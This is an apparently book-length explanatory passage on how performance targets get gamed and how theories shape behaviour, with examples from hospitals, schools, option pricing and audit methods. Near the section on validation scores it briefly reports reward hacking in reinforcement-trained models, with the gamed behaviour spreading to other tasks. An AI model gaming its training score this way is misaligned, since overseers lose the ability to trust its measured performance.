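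These findings confirm that many records were wrong, but they are weaker evidence about why. Officers can also make mistakes because the rules are complicated or nobody checks their work. A House of Commons committee that investigated the same problem in 2014 did blame targets, saying they gave officers a perverse incentive to misrecord crime.

How a target distorts behaviour depends on what it counts. In 2007 the Police Federation, which represents officers, complained that targets were leading to more arrests for petty offences. An arrest for a minor offence counts as much as one that took months of work, so a target for arrests encourages officers to pursue easy cases. A target for reducing crime gives them a reason to leave offences unrecorded.

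### Pupils near the pass mark

Many school systems judge schools by the percentage of pupils who reach a set standard. If the pass mark is 60, raising one pupil's mark from 58 to 60 improves the school's result, but raising another's from 30 to 50 does not. English schools faced this incentive when league tables counted GCSE passes at grade C or above, and critics said schools concentrated on pupils on the border between grades C and D.

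The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach measured the effect in Chicago in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They studied a local reform in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002, which both put pressure on schools to get more pupils over a standard. They compared fifth-grade pupils who took a test after it began to count with pupils who had similar earlier scores and took the same test before it counted.

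Reading and mathematics scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils, roughly the bottom fifth, gained little or nothing. The 1996 reform set stricter standards in some grades than in others, and the gains varied with the standard, which suggests that teachers shifted their attention to pupils who could reach it.

No one had to cheat for this to happen, and the middle pupils may really have learned more. The reform did reasonably well if the goal was to raise the number of competent pupils, but badly if the goal was to make sure that no child was left behind.

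### Choices for someone setting a target

The first decision is how much reward or penalty to attach to the result. A fixed wage makes most sense when the unmeasured work is vital and staff already want to do it well. But a target without consequences may achieve little, as happened with ambulance services between 1996 and 2002. A strong incentive is easier to justify when performance is clearly poor and nearly everyone agrees on what needs to improve. Propper and colleagues suggest that these conditions partly explain why the waiting-time targets worked, along with extra money and several years' notice. Their method can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the publicity and the threats to managers' jobs, so it doesn't show that the threats were necessary.

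If a target is likely to draw effort away from something important, one option is to measure the important thing as well. The eye department might have behaved differently if its targets had also covered overdue follow-ups. In the two-task model, better measurement of one task also makes it safer to reward the other. But every added target takes attention and creates another number to game, so it is best to add one only where neglect would do serious harm.

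A threshold is easy to understand, and it suits a promise that nobody will wait longer than a certain time. It works badly when every improvement matters. A patient whose heart has stopped benefits if an ambulance comes in six minutes instead of seven, or in nine instead of twelve, but neither improvement changes the percentage of patients reached within eight minutes. An average would count both, and it would give staff no special reason to alter a recorded time of eight and a half minutes. However, many slightly faster responses can hide a few very slow ones in an average. For schools, counting each pupil's progress would give teachers a reason to help the weakest pupils too.

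Targets that become stricter over time should follow a schedule announced in advance. England published its waiting limits years ahead, so a hospital could not get an easier target by deliberately underperforming. The schedule may turn out to be unrealistic, in which case it has to be revised without rewarding those who did the least to meet it.

Bevan and Hood recommend making measurement less predictable. A hospital that doesn't know which weeks will count can't save its extra staff for them, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. The government can publish the method in advance and the chosen weeks afterwards. Bevan and Hood also want independent checks of the data and more in-person visits, because ministers who have promised improvement have little reason to question good figures. None of this would end gaming, but they argue that the alternatives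 to targets, such as direct orders from central government, also have serious problems.

The level of the target matters too. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) found that the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven main waiting-time targets, and recommended having a few targets, based on how much care the service can provide. Davies, in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, accepts that targets have worked but warns that badly designed ones could do more harm than good. If a hospital lacks the beds and staff to treat patients in time, a stricter target cannot make it treat them faster, but its managers will still be under pressure to report that it has.

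## Whether theories of behaviour change the people they describe: the documentary The Trap

Hospital managers who game a target may want the same things as before and only be responding to a new reward. But in *The Trap: What Happened to Our Dream of Freedom*, a three-part BBC series from 2007, director Adam Curtis argues that a theory of people as selfish and calculating shaped modern government, and that people governed this way came to see themselves as the theory described them. If so, a measure can change what people want as well as what they do.

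### The argument of the series

Curtis draws on two bodies of theory. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. Public choice theory applies the economist's usual assumption of self-interest to politicians and officials. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. During the Cold War, game theorists such as John Nash modelled people as self-interested strategists. Public choice economists such as James Buchanan described public servants in similar terms.
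2. This picture spread through psychiatry, biology and politics, and weakened belief in public duty.
3. Governments put markets, performance targets and financial incentives in its place.
4. People gamed the targets, and also came to think of themselves as isolated individuals pursuing their own interests.

People can then mistake the behaviour in step 4 for proof of the theory in step 1. Curtis does not claim that anyone planned this. In *‘Our anger is being ironed out of us’*, Fitzpatrick quotes him as saying that the films tell the history of an ideology and do not allege a plot.

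The series describes how analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, tried their games on RAND's secretaries. The analysts expected the secretaries to act selfishly, but they cooperated.

In the original experiment, which differed slightly from this description, one secretary could take a sum of money, m, for herself, or the two could have a larger sum, m + g, if they agreed how to divide it. The theory predicted that they would split only the extra g equally, because the first secretary could have had m anyway. If m were $10 and g were $4, they would get $12 and $2. But the two had agreed beforehand to split everything equally, which would give them $7 each.

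The failed prediction was that the participants would strike an unequal bargain, not that they would betray each other. The experiment also involved only two people, who worked in the same place and had to get along afterwards.

Curtis gave Fitzpatrick a more recent example. The government raised the pay of NHS doctors and nurses in the hope that they would do more work, and was shocked when productivity did not rise. Curtis argues that nearly all of them were already working as hard as they could. This is a good argument against the theory in step 1, but it also raises a problem for step 4, because NHS staff had worked under targets for years by then and, on Curtis's own account, had not turned into the people the theory described.

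### What the critics dispute

Prospect's *Adam Curtis's paranoia* (2007) disputes the first and last steps of the chain. Against step 1, it argues that game theory studies how people take account of each other's likely responses, without recommending that anyone treat life as a contest, and that most of the recent work was about cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game, shows why the mathematics does not require selfishness. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets $2. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about money should defect, because that pays $1 more whatever the other player does.

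Suppose a player values each dollar the other player wins at a fraction *a* of a dollar of her own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*a* to her and defecting is worth 3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*. In both cases she should cooperate if *a* is more than one half. So the same theory predicts selfish or generous behaviour, depending on what the players care about. Curtis has a better case against people who used the theory and assumed that *a* was zero.

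Prospect objects to step 4 because it thinks Curtis greatly exaggerates the power of ideas, and it writes that academics "do not have such power". It argues that Machiavelli and Adam Smith wrote about self-interest centuries before Buchanan did, and that politicians were not selfless before economists described them as self-interested.

That last point is too sweeping. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) gives the example of the "Chicago Boys", Chilean economists whom Milton Friedman and his University of Chicago colleagues trained between 1955 and 1964. They rebuilt much of Chile's economy on free-market lines under General Pinochet. They needed his dictatorship to do it, but their ideas clearly mattered. MacKenzie, a sociologist, also notes that a theory built into procedures or software can affect people who doubt it or have never heard of it. For example, a nurse who has never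 read Buchanan may work under a bonus scheme that assumes he was right.

The reviewer in the London Review of Books concentrates on step 2. The reviewer finds it plausible that the idea of freedom shifted towards self-interest, but objects that Curtis hurries from mathematics to psychiatry, anthropology, genetics and politics as if they had "spontaneously converged", and suggests that following one idea closely, such as the selfish gene, might have made a coherent case. The objection is to Curtis's evidence, so his conclusion could still be true.

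Step 3, which neither review discusses much, is also weak because setting targets is poor evidence that ministers had accepted a particular theory of human nature. A government may set a target simply because it wants shorter waiting lists and needs to measure progress. Soviet planners ran an economy on targets, and had much the same trouble with gaming, without believing in public choice theory.

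### Three claims that need different evidence

Step 4 and the loop back to step 1 combine three claims. Each could be true without the others.

| Claim | What changes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People game the measure | Their behaviour, because the rewards have changed | The behaviour stops when the reward stops |
| Their motives change | What they care about | The behaviour continues without the reward, or appears where there is nothing to gain |
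| The theory comes to look right | How well the theory fits | The theory fits better after people start using it, and would not have done so otherwise |

The evidence on hospitals and police in the previous section strongly supports the first claim but has little bearing on the second. Hospitals that brought in extra staff only while their waiting times counted behaved like people whose motives had not changed. Some managers may even have gamed a target to protect a hospital they cared about. The Lucas critique similarly assumes that people respond to a new policy because their circumstances have changed, not their desires.

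### A fine for collecting children late

A field experiment in Israel comes closer to testing the second claim. *A Fine Is a Price*, by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), describes a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

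After the fine was introduced, the number of parents who came late rose for a few weeks and settled at roughly twice its earlier level. It should have fallen if a penalty discourages whatever it punishes. There was no such change at the centres without a fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but the number of late parents stayed high.

The best-known explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had felt bad about imposing on a teacher, but the fine led them to see lateness as extra childcare they could buy at a low price. By this account, they still saw it that way after the fine was removed, so the guilt did not return. This would be the kind of change in motive Curtis has in mind.

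Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which parents' motives stay the same. Parents did not know at first what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. They learned from the small fine that the worst likely consequence was mild. They still knew this after the fine ended, so they kept coming late.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended. But it shows that an incentive can have effects that outlast it. The result is a warning about small penalties in particular, because a fine of several hundred shekels would probably have made parents collect their children by four o'clock. Nobody taught the parents a theory of self-interest, so if their attitudes changed, the fine itself changed them.

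### Does studying economics make people selfish?

Economics students are an obvious group for testing whether a theory of selfishness can make people selfish, because they spend years learning models built on self-interest. But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics in the first place.

In *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?* (1991), John Carter and Michael Irons used a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Economics students proposed to keep $6.15 on average, and other students $5.44. The difference was already there among students who had just begun studying economics, which suggests that people inclined to keep more choose the subject, rather than that studying it changes them.

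In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) reached a different conclusion. They had Cornell students play the prisoner's dilemma for real money, with the payoffs given above. Overall, economics students defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. In groups that could talk freely and make promises before playing, the rates were nearly equal, at 28.6% and 25.9%. The next table covers the groups that could not make promises.

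| Students | Defected in first two years of study | In last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other subjects | 53.7% | 40.2% |

Most students seem to become more cooperative as they get older, but economics students hardly do. Frank and his colleagues took this as a sign that economics training limits the increase. The gap between economics students and the others grows from 20 points among younger students to about 30 among older ones, so these figures suggest that about two thirds of the later gap was already present in the younger group. But the younger and older students were different people, and the younger group had already taken some economics, so we can't tell from the table how much the training contributed.

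The same researchers asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100, or tell a shop that it had undercharged them. Students in a conventional economics course whose lecturer specialised in game theory tended to give less honest answers at the end of the term. The shift was smaller in an economics course whose lecturer worked on development, and smallest in an astronomy course. The study included only one class of each kind, so the lecturer may have mattered as much as the subject, and the students only reported what they would do.

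In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996), Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen tested actual behaviour by leaving stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, 32 before economics classes and 32 before other classes. People returned 56% of the envelopes from the economics classrooms and 31% of the others. The sample is small, and nobody knows who picked up each envelope, but the result doesn't suggest that economics students are less honest than others.

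University records allow larger studies. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) studied students at the University of Zurich, who decide every term whether to give a few francs to two funds for fellow students. They concluded that differences in giving came from who chose to study economics, not from the teaching. In *Selection or Indoctrination*, Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) tracked donations at the University of Washington. Economics students gave less often than others, but their courses did not change their giving. Students of other subjects gave less after taking an economics course.

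Daniele Girardi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Economics Make You Selfish?*, compared students in four intermediate economics courses with students on another course. They measured generosity before and after the courses, using games played for money, and found that the economics courses had no clear effect on how selfish students were or how selfish they expected others to be.

Together, these studies suggest that economics attracts somewhat less generous students, and that teaching the theory changes behaviour little, if at all. This is evidence against the simplest version of step 4, in which hearing that people are selfish makes them selfish. It is weaker evidence about how a whole career under rules that assume selfishness affects people.

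### Value capture

The philosopher Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes another way a measure can change motives, one that doesn't depend on a theory of selfishness. *Value capture* happens when someone with rich or half-formed values encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it.

Nguyen tells of a couple on a long-planned European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friends, but only walking came with a clear score. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen had a similar experience with rankings of philosophy journals, and nearly left the profession out of boredom before he gave up on the rankings.

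Using a proxy does not count as value capture if the person stays in charge of it. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a daily number of steps, check after a few months whether it has helped, and drop the target if it hasn't. But Nguyen counts it as capture when someone judges every actual decision by the number, even if they still say they care about health or truth. Nguyen suspects that this is as common as openly adopting the number as a value.

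The main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them, law schools pursued different aims, such as legal research or serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about which suited them. Once the rankings began, a school that followed its own aims fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants as a result, so most schools gave up those aims. Nguyen points out that the people running the schools may have kept their values and simply faced bad incentives. The applicants are a better example of people whose values changed, because in online discussions most seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake and assumed they should attend the highest-ranked school they could.

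Applicants also have incentives, because employers look at rankings, and it is hard to tell from a discussion forum how much someone's values have changed. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer example because no reward depended on it. Its compilers published it with a long report on how much it left out. According to Nguyen, governments mostly ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, though a government might also want a higher rank to impress its voters.

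Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong, since people often buy a tracker because they want to be pushed. But institutions design their measures to be easy to count and compare across thousands of people, so the measures seldom fit any one person well. People normally discover what suits them by trying something and noticing whether it leaves them absorbed or miserable, and someone who adopts a ready-made score stops adjusting in this way.

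In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that value capture is often harmful and asks exactly when it is. Neth starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, discussed in the section on choosing a measure, that maximising an incomplete proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. Neth finds their condition for serious harm too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted things can fall far enough, and too strong, because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad life can get.

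Neth proposes a simpler condition. Maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started if the proxy omits something that is now above its minimum, and every possible situation with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present one. Suppose a person's wellbeing is x + y, where x is exercise and y is friendship, and limited time keeps 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. If a tracker counts only x, maximising its count gives an x of about 4.25 and a y of zero.

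| Starting point (x, y) | Wellbeing at the start | After maximising x |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 |

A person with little of either gains slightly even from an obsession with exercise, while a person with a reasonable amount of both loses a lot. Both people would do best at about (3.32, 3.32). Neth's most practical remedy is to stop when life seems to be getting worse, but value capture makes that harder because a captured person judges how life is going by their step count.

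Value capture makes the second claim believable, but it supports only part of what Curtis says. The values of the couple who skipped the opera had narrowed, but the couple hadn't become more selfish, and a civil servant obsessed with a waiting-time figure may be working very hard for other people.

### Option prices and the formula that predicted them

The third claim is that a theory can start to look right because people use it. Sociologists call this *performativity*, and their best-documented example is the pricing of stock options.

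A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, building on ideas they developed alongside Robert C. Merton. The formula is based on the idea that a trader can copy an option by holding a mix of shares and debt.

Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $110 or $90 next month, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth $10 or nothing. A trader who buys half a share for $50, using $45 of borrowed money, will have the same $10 or nothing after repaying the loan. This costs $5, so the option should cost $5 too. If it cost more, anyone could sell the option, copy it with half a share and a loan, and keep the difference without risk. The full formula applies the same reasoning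 to prices that move all the time, with the trader constantly adjusting the shareholding and the loan.

Traders can look up every input to the formula except the share's volatility, which is how much its price will fluctuate. But they can work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility that would produce that price in the formula, called the *implied volatility*. If the formula is correct, all options on a share with the same end date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices, because the share has only one volatility.

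MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, reports that Black and Scholes found that prices in the small New York options market only roughly matched their formula. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, prices there were even further from the formula. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences were too small to matter economically.

Traders had helped to close the gap. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which pushed prices towards those on the sheets. The market also moved closer to the formula's assumptions that trading costs nothing and that traders can borrow freely. Trading costs fell, and regulators let professional options dealers borrow the full cost of their shares if their holdings were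 close to those calculated with the formula. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the theory succeeded because of these changes, and not because it described a pattern that was already there.

The formula stopped fitting prices after 19 October 1987, when the main American share index, the Dow Jones, fell by 22.6%. In a market with a typical annual volatility of 20%, an ordinary day's movement is about 1.3%, so under the formula a fall of that size is practically impossible. Ever since, options that pay out in a crash have been more expensive than the formula predicts. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* shows the pattern for options on the S&P 500 share index in January 1994, when implied volatility was higher for options with lower strike prices rather than the same for all. Rubinstein, in *Implied Binomial Trees*, calls the formula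 "increasingly unreliable over time" in the markets where it should work best.

The theory may have contributed to its own failure. Before the crash, many funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy, based on option theory, of selling as prices fell. Their selling probably pushed prices down further. MacKenzie uses the term *counterperformativity* for cases where using a theory makes it less accurate.

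How much the formula contributed to the earlier fit is open to dispute, because it appeared in the same year that the exchange opened. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, compared modern prices with those that New York brokers quoted between 1873 and 1875, a century before the formula. Many patterns were the same, including implied volatilities that varied with the strike price, but modern prices were generally lower. For a one-month option on a share with a volatility of 30%, implied volatility had fallen from 54% to 36%. If the share cost $100, that option would have sold for about $6.21 in the 1870s and $4.14 on a modern exchange, while the formula gives $3.45 (ignoring interest in each case).

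Mixon found that much of this fall happened as soon as the Chicago exchange began trading, and concluded that the exchange was the main cause and the formula a secondary one. The formula could still have helped the exchange to open and grow. MacKenzie quotes the exchange's lawyer, who recalled that the theory made options respectable after decades in which many people had considered them gambling.

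MacKenzie accepts that a better fit after people adopt a theory does not prove that the theory caused it. Using a formula also doesn't make it true in every case. If an algebra mistake by Black and Scholes had doubled every price, traders who used the formula to buy would have lost money, and others would have profited from their losses. Nobody can profit by betting against a mistaken belief about what motivates nurses, so a bad theory can survive more easily in public services. But the options case is not evidence that one did. It isn't evidence of changed motives either, because options traders were trying to make money both before and after 1973.

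A closer test of Curtis's argument is the US Federal Communications Commission's auctions of rights to radio frequencies, which began in 1994 under rules that game theorists had helped to write. Supporters of performativity often cite these auctions, but *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) concludes that they did not make auction theory, or any other theory, true.

The claim that a theory changed people's behaviour is interesting only if they would have behaved differently without it, and in a way that fitted it less well. A lower standard also makes it easy to claim too much. The sociologist Healy (2006) observes in *MacKenzie's Engine* that markets exist only because people keep acting them out, so in one sense every economic theory in use is part of what it describes.

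### Forecasts that help to make themselves accurate

Computer scientists have studied the same loop mathematically. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues consider a model whose predictions influence the outcomes it predicts.

Suppose a bank forecasts how many of every 100 borrowers will default, and charges more interest when it expects more defaults. Higher interest makes the loans harder to repay. If the number of defaults is 10 plus half the forecast, a bank that starts by expecting none and replaces its forecast each year with the latest result will see this:

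| Year | Forecast | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 5 | 18.75 | 19.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 |

The forecast settles at 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. From then on, new data will match it exactly. But the forecast is accurate partly because the bank acts on it. If the bank had charged interest as though it expected no defaults, only 10 borrowers would have defaulted.

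More generally, if the outcome is a + b × forecast, each update multiplies the forecast's distance from a/(1 − b) by b, so the forecasts settle there if b is between −1 and 1. With a = 10 and b = 1.5, forecasts starting at 0 would grow without limit, to 10, 25, 47.5 and so on. With b = −1 they would alternate between 0 and 10, as could happen if every driver followed a traffic forecast to whichever road was empty the day before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining more complicated models also settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

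They also show that the resting point is not always the most accurate forecast. Suppose the defaults also vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of half the forecast. A forecast of 20 is then right on average, but its mean squared error is 10², or 100. A forecast of 10 is too low by 5 on average, but the results vary less, so its mean squared error is only 5² + 5², or 50. Retraining would not settle on 10, because each update fits the latest results without accounting for the forecast's effect on them.

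The loop Curtis describes has the same form. A government that expects public servants to shirk introduces close supervision and bonuses, some staff lose their goodwill, and the next survey records more shirking. The size of the effect depends on b, the strength of the response. If b is 0.5, an original figure of 10 doubles to 20, but if b is 0.1, it rises only to about 11. The studies of economics students suggest a small response to being taught the theory, and the day-care study suggests a large response to one particular rule. Curtis shows that such a loop is possible but doesn't estimate its strength.

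Once the forecast has settled, a bank can't tell from its own records, however many it collects, whether its forecasts are causing some of the defaults or whether 20 in every 100 borrowers would default at any interest rate. To find out, it would have to vary the forecast, for example by charging a random group of borrowers the rate it would set if it expected 10 defaults in every 100. If 15 in every 100 of them defaulted instead of 20, the bank would know that its forecasts were contributing to the defaults.

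### How far the comparison with a validation score goes

A validation score and a theory of behaviour can mislead in a similar way. The winning model at the letters company scored 93% partly because the engineers chose it for its score on those 2,000 letters, and the bank's forecast is accurate partly because the bank acted on it. Both results are real, but they depend on how they were produced, so someone who sees only the numbers will read too much into them.

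Unlike the bank's borrowers, the 2,000 stored letters stay the same whichever model sorts them and however often the engineers look at the scores. The engineers' choices cause all the damage, so a fresh set of letters from the same source reveals it. Fresh data would not reveal the bank's problem, because the new borrowers are responding to the forecast too.

The stored letters in a validation set also have no motives, so value capture can't happen to them, but it can happen to the engineers. It has happened if engineers who began by wanting customers to get quick answers now care only about raising the score by another tenth of a percentage point, even if the letters are unchanged. A model that learns by reinforcement is a closer parallel to a worker under a target, because optimising the score changes how the model behaves and, as in the experiments on reward hacking, the new behaviour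 can spread to other tasks.

Once the company starts using its model, customers may also change what they write in response. They may discover that the word "legal" gets a faster reply and begin to use it in complaints about late parcels. Accuracy on the old validation set would then overstate how well the model sorts new letters. The company could recover the lost accuracy by retraining the model on recent letters, much as the bank did, but customers would still be writing "legal" in their complaints.

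## Checking whether a score in use still tracks the goal

The letters company would notice a change in what customers write only if someone kept reading new letters and working out where each one should have gone. This check is an *audit measure*, a separate measure of the goal that nobody is rewarded for improving. The main test is to record the rewarded measure and the audit measure, wait, and compare how much each has improved. If the rewarded measure has risen much more, part of its gain probably has nothing to do with the goal.

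The check compares gains because one measure may be harder than the other. If 90% of pupils pass one reading test and 70% pass another, the second may be harder. But pupils who have learned to read better should improve on both.

### Score inflation in Kentucky

Education researchers have used this check for decades. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) quotes a warning that the test designer E. F. Lindquist gave in 1951, more than twenty years before Campbell and Goodhart. Lindquist expected the continued use of a test to weaken its correlation with what it was meant to measure, because teachers would start to treat the tested behaviour as their real objective. Scores then rise faster than learning, which researchers call *score inflation*.

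In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to how their results on a new state test changed from one year's pupils to the next. A sample of Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that covered similar skills but brought schools no rewards. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, RAND, 1998) examined how far the large gains on the state test reflected real learning.

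Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil ahead of 77% of the earlier year group. The state's NAEP reading scores fell slightly over the same two years, so none of the gain carried over to that test. *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports Koretz's conclusion that "the gains in the state test were bogus."

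*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky's teachers attributed the early gains in scores much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

A gap between two tests can also arise without inflation, because one test matches the curriculum better or the samples differ by chance. Koretz therefore treats a gap as a sign of inflation only if it is large and the tests have similar aims. Kentucky's gap easily meets this standard, but it was not typical. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024 and found that state scores rose an average of 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Two earlier studies it cites found a difference of 0.08.

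The result can also depend on which years and pupils a researcher compares. In 2000, RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* checked gains on the Texas state test against NAEP and concluded that Texas's progress was nothing special. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that an earlier RAND study had rated Texas highly, using all seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996 and adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. The later study made no such adjustment and gave more weight to other tests. Anyone planning an audit should settle these choices before seeing the results.

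### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the letters company wants to know whether the share of letters reaching the right department within a day has risen from 80% to 85%. A clerk traces a random sample of letters before the change and another sample after it. The number needed in each sample is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% level, at which the company would wrongly report a change one time in twenty if nothing had changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the company would detect a true rise of this size four times out of five. Here n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900. Tracing 1,000 letters before and 1,000 after leaves some margin for letters the clerk can't trace.

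| True rise | Letters needed before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | about 200 |
| 80% to 85% | about 900 |
| 80% to 82% | about 6,000 |

With only 100 letters in each sample, the margin of error on the change is more than 10 points either way. A measured rise of 5 points could reflect a true fall of 5 or a true rise of 15. If an audit this small finds no significant improvement, the company has learned very little and should not conclude that its main measure is inflated.

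The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so a school audit needs more pupils than the formula gives. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools per state, for each subject and grade. Even so, Reardon and colleagues put the reliability of its two-year changes at 0.45, which means less than half of the variation in these changes between states and years is real. If a state's gain is 0.10 standard deviations above the average, its true lead is probably about 0.045, by the same reasoning as for a winning validation score. Two years of NAEP results were enough to reveal a gap as large as Kentucky's, but they could easily miss a typical gap in a single state.

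### Results bunched just past a threshold

Sometimes the rewarded results contain signs of manipulation. If a reward depends on reaching a threshold, an investigator can look for too few results just below it and too many just above. The usual method is to fit a smooth curve to the counts further away, extend it across the threshold, and compare it with the actual counts there. These invented figures are for an exam with a pass mark of 60.

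| Mark | Pupils expected from the smooth curve | Actual pupils | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 208 | 208 | 0 |
| 58 | 204 | 150 | −54 |
| 59 | 200 | 90 | −110 |
| 60 | 196 | 350 | +154 |
| 61 | 192 | 202 | +10 |
| 62 | 188 | 188 | 0 |

About 164 pupils, or 41% of those expected to score 58 or 59, seem to have moved from just below the pass mark to just above it. The counts don't show how this happened. Examiners may have rounded marks up, or the rules may allow a second look at narrow failures. Extra effort is an unlikely explanation because pupils can hardly aim for exactly 60. Hospital staff, however, can aim to finish treating a patient just before a deadline, and the peak at four hours in English emergency departments seems to have come largely from real changes in care.

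Bunching also misses some manipulation. If a teacher adds ten marks to every paper, the whole distribution moves and no spike appears.

### Answer patterns and teacher cheating in Chicago

Teachers who alter answer sheets may leave other traces. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for them in *Rotten Apples* (2003), using Chicago pupils' answers from 1993 to 2000 to every question on a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. The data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each class once per year.

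They combined two indicators. One was an unusual swing in scores. Cheating raises a class's scores this year but teaches the pupils nothing, so their gain next year should be unusually small. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class in the middle both years scores 0.5. One that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 1.71.

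The other indicator combined four signs of suspicious answers:

- a block of identical answers from many pupils that was very unlikely to occur by chance
- answers that were unusually similar across the whole test
- much greater similarity on some questions than on others
- pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right

Either indicator can be high by chance, so Jacob and Levitt looked at how often the two occurred together. Among classes with fairly ordinary answers, the chance of an extreme swing in scores hardly depended on how suspicious the answers looked, but it rose steeply among the most suspicious classes. If, for example, 5% of ordinary classes have an extreme swing, then 50 out of 1,000 classes with very suspicious answers should have one by chance. If 150 do, Jacob and Levitt would attribute the other 100 to cheating, although they couldn't prove which classes had cheated.

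Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on at least one of the four parts of the test in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cut-offs used. These estimates are probably too low, because the method missed much of the cheating that the researchers simulated by altering real answer sheets. It caught less than 60% of cases when they changed six consecutive answers for half a class, and only 4% when they changed three answers for a quarter of the class. It rarely raised false alarms, flagging only 2% of simulated classes in which a good teacher had raised scores by as much as the six-answer changes did.

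In 2002 the Chicago school system let the researchers test the method in the field (Jacob and Levitt, 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). Specially trained staff retested 117 classes a few weeks after the main test, using a different version and guarding the answer sheets. Of these classes, 76 were suspect, 72 because the method had marked them and four because of anonymous tips. The table shows gains in reading since the previous year. A typical gain was about 15 points.

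| Classes | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes most likely to have cheated lost more than half their gain. Pupils may try less hard on a retest that doesn't count, but the other classes with large gains kept all of theirs, so lack of effort can't explain the difference. The contrast was smaller in mathematics, where gains fell from 30.0 to 19.3 in the most suspect classes and from 28.8 to 25.5 in the high-gain classes with ordinary answers. The school system opened investigations into 29 classes. The retest also cleared teachers whose classes' large gains might otherwise have looked suspicious.

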